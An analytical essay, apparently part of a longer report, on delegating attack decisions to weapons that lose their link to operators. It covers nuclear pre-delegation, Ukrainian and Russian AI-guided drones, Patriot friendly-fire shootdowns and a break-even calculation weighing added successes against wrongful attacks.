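American presidents faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when a Soviet surprise attack might have killed them or cut them off from their forces. Dwight Eisenhower authorised senior officers to use nuclear weapons under set conditions if there was no time to reach him, and wrote parts of the instructions himself. Between his presidency and Gerald Ford's, up to seven top commanders held such authority, according to Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017). The United States reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of it in 1976. It is not publicly known whether any of it remains.

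The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying difficulty the "always/never" problem. Leaders wanted nuclear weapons always to be available when they ordered their use, but never to go off by accident or without authority. Measures that help with one often harm the other. A general who may have to launch after Washington has been destroyed needs everything a launch requires, so his subordinates may be unable to tell an unauthorised order from a genuine one. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, civilian control, which delegation also makes harder to meet. Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would strike Soviet planes on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack.

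Instructions written in advance could also be crude. One plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two countries, and responding to a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

Feaver and Geers think the case for delegation was much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped air-defence missiles, which had only a short time to work and would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada. The same reasoning supports delegating to Aegis more than to a drone searching enemy territory. Feaver and Geers add that the president would in theory have resumed control as soon as communications returned, but that this would have been difficult in a fast-moving crisis.

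The comparison fails in an important way because Eisenhower delegated to people. A general had to judge whether "the urgency of time and circumstances" really prevented him from reaching the president, while a drone may detect only that its orders have stopped. A person can also doubt the instruments. Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp, describes a Russian officer during the Cold War who declined to report a false warning of a missile attack, although his computers rated the data as highly reliable.

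Nobody ever used the delegated nuclear authority in war, so its history can't show how often such arrangements go wrong. An army might delegate to thousands of drones and see them attack every day. But if it accepts that many jammed drones will go home without attacking, it can set much stricter limits on when they may attack without a link than nuclear planners thought they could set for their weapons.

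### Command without control

Supporters of delegation often call the role left to people "meaningful human command", a term Devitt introduced. Hepworth and colleagues contrast it with meaningful human control, in which a person oversees a system directly, understands what it is doing and has time to intervene. They think it makes little sense to buy autonomous machines and then restrict them to what a supervisor can follow. They would treat a machine more like a subordinate under mission command. Mission command depends on mutual trust, which they accept does not apply to machines, so they would have commanders build confidence through training and testing instead.

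Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, takes a similar view in War on the Rocks, stressing the human judgement involved in authorising force before a weapon is deployed. Older weapons give this view some support, since a gunner can't call back a shell either, and people still attribute the decision to a human. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two at a place a person chose, while a Harpy may fly for hours before its software picks a target that nobody on the side that launched it knew about.

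Critics think no amount of preparation can make up for that difference. Devitt quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wrote in 2012 that the person who verifies a target and starts an attack on it must be well informed and have enough time to deliberate. Under her directive, the commander has time to deliberate but can't have information about a target that has not yet appeared. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene in time and switch them off. It also wants a ban on those that select and attack human beings.

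Annett and Giordano (2026) make a more limited criticism in *Losing the Loop*, written for the US National Defense University. They count authority over a system's design as a form of human involvement. But they warn that as more judgement moves into design and policy, people stop deliberating at the point of action, and responsibility spreads across everyone who worked on the system.

Carey answers that a commander remains responsible because he chose the map and the weapon's settings. Jensen and Sharp expect states to use autonomous weapons and think they can do so lawfully, but argue that commanders can't be responsible for an errant weapon they cannot turn off. They want every autonomous weapon to include a way for people to intervene. Jamming may block that intervention, so a weapon could meet their condition at launch and fail it a few minutes later.

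The critics' case is strongest against weapons that target people. A soldier who was a legitimate target at launch may be wounded or trying to surrender when the weapon finds him hours later, and whoever launched it could not have known that. The case is weaker against a Harpy attacking an isolated air-defence radar, because the target is equipment, although the radar's crew could still be trying to surrender.

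## What has happened where weapons carried on without a link?

Ukrainian crews have flown thousands of combat missions with drones that can finish an attack after the link fails. In most of the attacks described in detail, a person picked the target first. Reports of software picking the target are rarer, and they are harder to check because they come mainly from the side that launched the weapon or the side that collected the wreckage.

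### A person picks the target, the software finishes

In November 2025, a Ukrainian first-person-view drone lost contact with its operator while attacking what was probably a Russian tank. The operator had already selected the target, and an AI-assisted guidance system steered the drone into it. Amy McAuliffe, a visiting professor at the University of Notre Dame, recounts the strike in Salon, but she doesn't name the unit or say who confirmed the hit. She describes the target only as a "probable" tank, so it is unclear what the hit achieved.

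The attack at Borysivka is better documented, because another drone livestreamed the Bumblebee hitting the wall. Two piloted drones had already failed against the same place, so this is close to a comparison of the two methods. But there were only three flights, and the jamming may have changed between them.

By spring 2025, Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights, according to a manufacturer's pamphlet cited by The New York Times, and pilots said they had flown thousands more since. These figures don't show how many flights hit their targets. Russian technicians who took apart a damaged Bumblebee found faults typical of a prototype but expected the technology to prove effective. Their opinion carries some weight because they had no reason to praise a Ukrainian weapon.

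NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, makes a module called Underdog that adds the same ability to other companies' drones. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and places a cursor over it on his screen, and a window opens with a steady close-up. If he approves, the software keeps that object in view and steers towards it. In a test that the newspaper's reporter watched, the driver of an SUV tried for half an hour to escape an unarmed drone and failed. The test was easy, though, because the car moved slowly in daylight, with no trees or power lines in the way and no other vehicles that the software could have mistaken for it.

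Early Underdog modules could take control of a drone 400 metres from its target. By summer 2025, that distance had reached 2,000 metres, which lets the pilot hand over control before the drone enters the worst of the jamming. It also lengthens the time in which the pilot may be unable to take back control, from 20 seconds to 100 at 72 kilometres an hour.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked dozens of Russian bombers with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a newsletter article, reports that at least 13 planes were destroyed and that, according to the service's agents, AI took over when drones lost contact with their pilots. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* also attributes the claim to Ukraine. Nobody outside the service can tell how much the software contributed without knowing how many of the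 117 drones lost contact. Bombers parked on an airfield are among the easiest targets to recognise, and few civilians are likely to be near them.

Even the word "autonomously" does not reliably show what the software did. *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* reports a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, that a new system automates 95 percent of an interception, from launching the interceptor to destroying the Russian attack drone. The operator still selects the target and gives the command, and so keeps the decision that matters most here, although it may be a very small part of the work.

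### Hit rates with and without onboard guidance

The most quoted comparison comes from CSIS, an independent think tank, which says that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The summary of its report doesn't give the number of flights behind either range. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, so the figures are best read as what users and makers told CSIS.

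The same summary says that units can often achieve their objective with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That roughly fits the success rates, since a force needs an average of 1.3 drones per success at 75 percent and a little over eight at 12 percent. But CSIS also says that precision is "not very high" and that Ukrainian forces expect a drone to land within a reasonable radius of the target. That may be enough against a group of tents, but a drone that lands five metres from a tank has probably failed.

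Onboard guidance can help only with attacks that would otherwise fail for lack of a link. Without jamming and interference, Jakub Jajcay's team would have hit its target on about 68 percent of sorties instead of 43 percent. If guidance had worked as well as his pilots did with a clear picture, the team would have succeeded about 1.6 times as often. CSIS reports a much larger improvement, of three or four times, which is plausible only where jamming defeats most flights or the pilots are unskilled.

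Ukrainian technicians who work with these weapons told The New York Times that the weapons tend to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. This is compatible with the CSIS figures, because the software may do worse than a good pilot with a clear picture but better than the same pilot with a frozen screen.

Suppose a pilot's link holds on 63 percent of flights, and he hits the target on 68 percent of those, while the software hits on half of all flights, with or without the link. The pilot alone succeeds on 43 percent of flights and the software alone on 50 percent. If the pilot steers while he can and the software takes over when the link fails, they succeed on 61 percent. The software's 50 percent hit rate is invented, and the 61 percent figure assumes that the pilot always marks the target before he loses the picture. Under those assumptions, a military gains most by keeping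 its pilots and adding the software as a fallback.

Interceptors, drones that attack other drones, have the highest claimed success rate. A picture caption in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives it as "as high as 95%" with AI assistance. That figure is the top of a range and applies to targets against an empty sky, so it is weak evidence of how well a drone can find a truck among trees.

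### How many drones can do this?

In 2024, according to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds it built that year. By the end of 2025, NORDA Dynamics alone had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules to front-line units. That would equal about 1 percent of the 4.5 million first-person-view drones that manufacturers built that year. The true share must have been higher, because other companies make such systems too.

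According to McAuliffe, there is no reliable count of these drones for 2026, but reports of their use suggest that they make up only a small percentage of the millions both sides have deployed. Valle reported in June 2026, in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, that crews still flew drones to the target by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last part of the flight. Still, use had clearly grown. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War thought that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale, but by the end of that year The New York Times found drones with autonomous features in daily combat.

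Russia has been adding similar equipment to the Geran, its version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed Shahed with a camera, an AI module and radio control to 19 June 2025. It says a newer model, the Geran-4, finds and strikes targets by itself. McAuliffe describes some Gerans as less autonomous, with a person selecting the target before the drone's computer guides the end of the flight. The two sources may be describing different versions.

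### What the wreckage of a V2U can prove

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that reportedly entered service in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered examples found a small Nvidia computer able to run AI software. McAuliffe writes that the drone's systems would let it recognise objects, follow them and choose among them without an operator after launch. Frontliner reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U near Pokrovsk in October 2025 and describes it as picking its own targets.

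International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* cites a parts list from Ukraine's military intelligence agency that includes the Nvidia computer (a Jetson Orin module), an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor, a Swiss microcontroller, and Chinese motors and batteries. The agency concluded that the drone navigates by comparing its camera view with stored photographs of the terrain, probably because Ukrainian jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable.

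A camera and stored photographs therefore show only that a drone can navigate. The Jetson Orin module shows that a weapon had enough computing power to recognise objects, but not what its programmers used that power for. It is a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia sells it to students and start-ups. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence reported finding the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M, according to The Insider.

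The V2Us recovered in late 2025 provided a stronger clue, because they no longer had the external communications that would suggest an operator was controlling them. Nobody can steer or call off a drone that has no receiver, but such a drone could just be flying to fixed coordinates. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish newspaper report on a later Russian attack, notes that drones without antennas could be following a route programmed before launch. Russia has another reason to leave out the radio. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser on defence technology, has said that AI can make attack drones harder for Ukraine's electronic intelligence to detect, UNN reports.

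The software is better evidence than the hardware. If investigators can read it, they may find which types of object programmers trained it to recognise and attack. This would show only what the drone could do on any flight. To learn what it targeted on a particular flight, investigators would also need its orders and a record of what it detected, and an explosion may destroy both.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

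On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. It killed Oleksii Svirin, 41; Roman Karpii, 48; and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run.

The main account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, which relies on Ukrainian military commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They believed people had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station, where its software would choose the exact point to hit, most likely a propane tank. The drone didn't reach its target because it failed to get round a building.

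The investigators had several reasons for this conclusion. The drone was in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report. The drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian officials said the onboard computer was unencrypted, so experts could see its stored terrain images and the code showing which objects the software was trained to attack.

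Kramer's newspaper checked part of this. Ukrainian officials showed its reporters two other drones that had failed to explode. The reporters photographed an Nvidia module inside each, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that it was a Jetson Orin. But Meduza points out that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. So the reporters confirmed that Russia had put these computers in drones, but the account of what the fatal drone's software did still depends on Ukrainian investigators. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and the other news stories about the strike repeat Kramer's findings, so they don't confirm them independently.

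Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. If the Ukrainian reading of the code is right, the code is surely better proof, because the module alone fits too many other explanations.

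People had chosen the petrol station, although headlines call the drone "fully autonomous". McAuliffe describes this as less comprehensive autonomous targeting than the V2U's. The software was less constrained than that of the Bumblebee at Borysivka, whose crew had pointed it at one building, but more constrained than that of a Harpy searching a whole area for a radar. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool" that had been trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

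The deaths are therefore poor evidence that software confuses civilian targets with military ones. Local air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming its test drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If they are right, people decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the software's error seems to have been hitting a wall. The drone had no link to a pilot, who, watching live video, might have seen a young woman running and turned it away, or might have steered it round the building and blown up a propane tank.

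### The ten drones and the Libyan precedent

Software reportedly had much more freedom in the 2024 test of ten Ukrainian quadcopters. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made the test public and described the drones as set to destroy anything in a given area. Its source, the Ukrainian drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that nobody had a connection to the drones or could see their video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". According to UNITED24 Media, operators later flew other drones to the area, near Bakhmut, and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck.

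His statements remain the only evidence that the test killed anyone. McAuliffe questions whether the drones chose their targets, because some reports say the crew had preprogrammed the drones. That might mean the crew loaded the coordinates of known positions, in which case the software chose little. It might equally mean they loaded only the boundaries of the area.

Even if Kokhanovskyy's account is entirely true, two soldiers and a truck is a modest result for ten drones. The test also couldn't have shown whether the software can tell soldiers from civilians, because a drone that attacks everything it sees doesn't have to distinguish them. The operators who inspected the area could see only what the drones had hit, not what the drones would have done if a villager had walked past.

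Fedorov described a more recent test in a July 2026 interview. He said Ukraine had used a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, but had not mass-produced it. He was well placed to know about the strikes, but he is not a disinterested witness. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, which reports his account, adds that he might like to join a company working on the weapon if he moved into business. He gave no date for the strikes, and Meduza reports no known deaths from these tests. UNITED24 Media reports that rules at his former ministry prohibit fully autonomous operation.

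*New Scientist*'s claim of a first depends on how one reads an older report from Libya. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo there described how forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar had retreated a year earlier. The panel wrote that drones and other weapons, including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, had hunted them down. It called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and said that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

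Newspapers around the world reported the first attack on people by a killer robot, which went further than the panel had. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody, and its wording left open whether the drones that pursued the convoys were autonomous or remotely controlled. It described what the Kargu-2 was programmed to do but did not show that anyone had used it that way in a particular attack. The head of STM, which makes the drone, said it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. STM had an obvious interest in denying the story, but a manufacturer's advertising could also have led the panel to overstate the drone's autonomy. Nobody has since published evidence that settles whether the drones attacked people autonomously.

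### An operator for now, or no operator at all

Ukrainian specialists disagree about how much more autonomy to give weapons. The expert in UNN's article who wants an operator to guide the weapon to the target's area does not expect operators to disappear in the short or medium term. His approach would reduce navigation errors, but the drone could still pick the wrong vehicle after the operator had brought it to the right street.

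Others would set the limit on autonomy at a later stage. Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that a human should make the final decision. Her company compares camera images with a map to correct a weapon's aim, and it designs some weapons for a person in the loop and others for a person on the loop. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, said that AI can compare a camera image with stored examples and steer towards a match, but that it doesn't understand the situation as an operator does. A captain in the Khartia Brigade, the unit that flew the Bumblebee at Borysivka, said his side was at an early stage of autonomy, which he likened to the first floor of the Empire State Building.

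Fedorov wants to increase drones' autonomy faster, partly because Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. In 2025, as digital minister, he told RBC-Ukraine that he expected drones first to strike better under jamming, then to reach certain points without a connection, and eventually to work together in swarms. As defence minister he went further and predicted cheap drones that would search for targets and destroy them, dev.ua's *Fedorov* reports. Caspian Post's *Enter the Killer Robots* says he ultimately wants machines to do all the fighting, with no people left in the area where drones now kill anyone who moves.

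Fedorov lost his post in July 2026, Michigan Public (2026) reports. His ideas had at times conflicted with those of military leaders, including the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, who still fights some battles with traditional tactics. Ukraine may therefore no longer share all of Fedorov's aims. But his arguments still apply, because Rubicon still hunts pilots and Ukraine is still short of soldiers.

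### Nobody has counted the wrong targets

Combat evidence supports the limited claim that terminal guidance lets some attacks succeed after the link has failed. It probably helps most where jamming is heaviest. The published results for weapons that choose their own targets are limited to attacks on a couple of soldiers and a truck, some undated strikes in Crimea, and a drone that hit a wall.

There is almost no evidence about wrongful attacks. A drone that has lost its link can't send back its last few seconds of video, so its crew needs another way to learn what it hit. Another drone was filming at Borysivka, and operators inspected the ground after the test near Bakhmut. In ordinary fighting, there may be no camera to spare, and a crew that sends one is usually checking whether the attack worked. If a jammed drone misses its truck and kills a farmer in the next field, the crew may record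 only a miss.

The strike in Zaporizhzhia came to light because it happened in a city with a working emergency service and a forensic team examined the wreckage. Investigators can rarely do that in a strip of land where drones attack anyone who moves. Even when they can, they may not be able to tell whether software or a pilot caused a death if the drone's computer was destroyed, because a piloted drone and a self-guiding one can leave the same crater.

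Even if observers checked 300 attacks that software had finished and found no wrongful ones, they could not confidently rule out a true rate of 1 percent. At that rate, they would still have about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. If 50,000 Underdog modules flew one attack each, a 1 percent rate would mean about 500 wrong targets hit.

Piloted drones, guided bombs and shells also hit wrong targets, so the useful comparison is how often this happens with and without onboard guidance. To measure that, an army would have to record every attack of both kinds under similar conditions and inspect the misses as carefully as the hits.

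## What can go wrong when no one can call the weapon back?

If a weapon with a working link attacks the wrong target, someone may notice and stop the next attack. Without a link, the weapon can repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition, fuel or permitted time, and other weapons running the same software may be making the same mistake.

### How long a mistake lasts

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) assumes a weapon that works properly most of the time. He defines its damage potential as the harm it could do between when it starts to go wrong and when a person can correct it. This depends on the power of each attack, how fast the weapon can attack, its ammunition and range, and how long correction takes.

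He compares weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking software. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has good reason to expect there. If the software is faulty, the missile can hit a wrong target only within a small area. A Harpy flies for several hours and can make the same error anywhere it goes, but only once, because it destroys itself. A drone that carried several missiles and flew home could make the error repeatedly.

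Suppose 20 such drones each carry six missiles and fire one every 10 minutes, and a fault makes them mistake friendly lorries for enemy ones. If supervisors notice within 10 minutes and stop the whole group, the drones make 20 wrongful attacks, but they can make 120 if nobody can reach them.

Most attack drones in Ukraine fly only once, so a crew can keep a fault from recurring by not launching the next drone. But the crew has to learn about the fault first, and a jammed drone sends back no picture of what it hit. A brigade that launches 40 drones a day and inspects the ground the next morning may launch all 40 before it learns of the fault.

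Scharre worries most about many weapons failing together. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once, because people in the same situation often reach different conclusions, but copies of a program would all respond in the same way. He recounts that on the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, the computers on eight aircraft shut down as they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew where the line was, but no test had revealed that the software would fail there.

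Better testing reduces the number of such faults. According to figures Scharre cites, very rigorous testing can leave as few as 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, with more than 20 million lines, would still have at least 2,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but nobody could know in advance which ones.

Few autonomous weapons existed when Scharre wrote, so he drew much of his evidence from nuclear power stations, airliners and spacecraft. His closest military example was an air-defence system with people at the controls.

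### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, can run in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise each shot, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted eight successes and one probable success. American crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

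The first was a British Tornado. It was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when a Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot classified missiles partly by how they flew. Patriot's programmers had used criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than concentrating on those Iraq might have, and a jet coming in to land met those criteria.

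The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, most likely because its identification equipment had lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. They fired without breaking any rule. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that they had acted in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

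Poor communications contributed to the mistake. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The British inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It lists "autonomous" operation, meaning a battery fighting without its normal connections, as one of the causes. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) seems to use the word in the same sense in its advice that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units".

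After losing the Tornado, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before any shot. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the system's screens. An officer at a battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, without intending to fire. But his batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of why Patriot crews had trusted the system too much. The pilot, Nathan White, died, and the military took more than 20 months to publish its findings, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

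The standby rule was meant to add human judgement, but it turned an order to get ready into an order to fire. Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley calls this hindsight, and he is probably right, since the officer had no clear reason to doubt that the target was a missile. Recall helps only if somebody realises in time that the weapon is heading for the wrong target.

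### Why the supervisors did not help

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that Army investigators criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". A series of tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but training did not cover this. Crews practised set drills and had little experience of questioning the software. In 1992, Hawley had warned the Army about using the automatic mode, and he later concluded that Patriot with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

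The Defense Science Board also thought that the way crews operated Patriot was poorly suited to the war in Iraq. Crews were trained to trust the software and let the system run largely automatically, as they would need to do against heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while nine ballistic missiles came within Patriot's responsibility. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy flights at 4,000 to 1.

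This explains how a low error rate produced such a bad record. The Americans shot down their own side's aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties, or about once in 20,000, but they made only 11 engagements, so those two were 18 percent of the total. The imaginary weapon that searched for four launchers among 300 civilian lorries had the same problem.

People did prevent further shootdowns, though human supervision may add little to a single shot decided within a minute by a crew taught to trust the machine. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and they did not fire again during the campaign. Scharre thinks the conditions that led to the Tornado shootdown would probably have recurred, and that a Patriot nobody could stop might have shot down many more aircraft. He accepts that the F/A-18 accident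 was so unusual that it probably would not have happened again.

Hawley says the decision to stop Patriot took it out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission to fire. Coalition troops were lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to intercept. An army could likewise keep autonomous drones on the ground, but its order would not reach those already flying without a link.

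Some of the remedies proposed after 2003 would work without a link. Planners can load safe corridors for friendly aircraft into a weapon before launch, and programmers can narrow its criteria to the equipment a particular enemy owns. But the Defense Science Board's main remedy for Patriot was more operator control, which requires a link that a jammed drone doesn't have.

### People under fire make mistakes too

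Human crews also attacked their own side during those weeks in 2003. On 23 March, an American A-10 aircraft fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) cites poor communications and a battle plan that changed during the fighting, and says the pilots acted appropriately given what they knew. Two days later, a British tank fired on another outside Basra, killing two soldiers, and on 28 March an A-10 killed a soldier in a British vehicle, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*.

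More recent cases show that experience and better equipment have not solved the problem. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and nearly hit a second aircraft while defending ships against Houthi drones and missiles (The War Zone, *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) attributes the incident partly to rushed training and failed equipment. In March 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait. Unnamed sources said a single Kuwaiti pilot had launched three missiles at them, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). All six crew members survived, but one pilot was shot down again over Iran about a month later (CBS News, *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*, 2026).

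If the early reports are right, the Kuwaiti case slightly weakens Scharre's contrast between people and software, because one frightened or confused person can also repeat a mistake. But other Kuwaiti pilots did not make the same error, whereas drones with the same faulty software might have.

People also prevent wrongful attacks. In April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was guiding a bomb by remote control towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The crew's recording later showed an Orthodox church and nothing anyone could positively identify as a radar. If the link had failed in those last 12 seconds, the bomb might have hit the church.

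These stories do not show whether people or software make more mistakes per attack. Software might well do better than tired crews on some tasks, and Scharre himself expects machines to be more precise in many ordinary situations. But after a link fails, the immediate choice is between letting the software attack and calling off the attack. Even if the software is more reliable than an exhausted soldier, letting it attack could still be worse than having the weapon fly home.

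### When the software is sure and wrong

An army could program its weapons to attack only when the software is very confident about a target. That would screen out many doubtful cases, but software can be confident and wrong. In an experiment that Scharre describes, published in 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune gave image-recognition networks pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The networks classified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence.

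Recognition software has improved enormously since then, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a modern drone would make such an error. But it shows why a confidence threshold is not enough. A weapon with a threshold of 99 percent would have accepted those pictures, and the people who set the threshold could not have guessed which patterns would fool the weapon. An enemy that captures a drone can search for such patterns at leisure and paint them on decoys, or on a lorry it wants the drone to attack.

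A person can reject a target because it makes no sense. Scharre gives the example of coordinates for the crew's own base, which a soldier would dismiss as a mistake. Software can do the same only if somebody has anticipated the case and loaded the base's position.

Weather can cause identification errors without any enemy action, as overturned vehicles did for the Google algorithm. Fog hides the outline of a vehicle, and snow covers its markings. If conditions change after launch, a weapon with a link can at least send its operator a picture. Without a link, the operator has to rely on earlier tests, which may have taken place in clear weather.

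### A break-even calculation

How reliable does the software have to be before delegation is worth it? The probability that a link survives until a person decides is q, as in the earlier calculation of what human approval costs. If the link fails, suppose the software hits a proper target with probability a (called m in that calculation) and a wrong one with probability w. Compared with calling off the attack, delegation then adds, for each sortie:

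successes added = (1 − q) × a

wrongful attacks added = (1 − q) × w

For example, if a = 0.5 and w = 0.05, delegation adds ten successes for every wrongful attack (0.5 / 0.05 = 10). Delegation is then worthwhile only if the army thinks the good of ten successes outweighs the harm of one wrongful attack.

The ratio of the two quantities does not depend on the link's reliability, q, because both contain the factor (1 − q). The table shows the results for 1,000 sorties, first if one wrongful attack counts as much as five successes, then if it counts as much as twenty.

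| Links that survive (q) | Successes added | Wrongful attacks added | Net gain at a weight of 5 | Net gain at a weight of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 5 | +25 | −50 |
| 60% | 200 | 20 | +100 | −200 |
| 10% | 450 | 45 | +225 | −450 |

Heavier jamming increases the net gain or loss from letting weapons decide, but it never turns a loss into a gain. An official who argues that enemy jamming leaves no choice but to let the weapons decide has shown that a lot is at stake, but still has to show that the software is good enough.

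Jamming can matter indirectly by making the alternatives to delegation more expensive. Suppose 40 percent of links survive, 60 percent of the attacks that people then approve succeed, and delegation would add 300 successes and 30 wrongful attacks per 1,000 sorties. The army could get the same 300 successes by flying another 1,250 sorties with human approval. At $500 each, those sorties would cost $625,000, or about $21,000 for each wrongful attack avoided, assuming the human crews make no wrongful attacks themselves. If only 10 percent of links survive, the cost per wrongful attack avoided rises to about $83,000. If no links survive, extra sorties won't help, and the army must use a cable or a mortar, or choose a different target.

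The results also depend on a and w staying the same, which they may not. If fog cuts a to 0.3 and doubles w to 0.1, the break-even weight falls from ten to three. If enemy decoys waste half of the attacks that would have succeeded, a falls to 0.25 and the break-even weight to five. Heavy jamming may also lower the break-even weight, because it often disrupts satellite navigation and can send a drone into an area where it should not attack.

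A success may also be worth more to a side that is losing. An army about to be driven out of a city might value one destroyed missile launcher as highly as a stronger army values five. Scarcity can also make a success more valuable, since the first launcher destroyed in a week probably matters more than the fiftieth. These are real reasons to accept a worse ratio, but they don't reduce the harm to the people at the petrol station or in the friendly trench. A government that is losing also has a strong motive to believe optimistic figures for its software.

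The same average error rate can produce a few wrongful attacks in every operation or a great many in one. If 1,000 drones lose their links in an operation and each has an independent 5 percent chance of a wrongful attack, the army should expect about 50 such attacks, and almost certainly between 30 and 70. If instead the drones share a fault that appears in one operation out of 20 and makes every drone attack the wrong target, the long-run average is the same, but 19 operations have no wrongful attacks and the other has 1,000. If the army tried these drones in ten operations, it would have a 60 percent chance of never seeing the fault. Even one wrongful attack is a tragedy, but 1,000 in an afternoon could destroy a friendly brigade or bring another country into the war.

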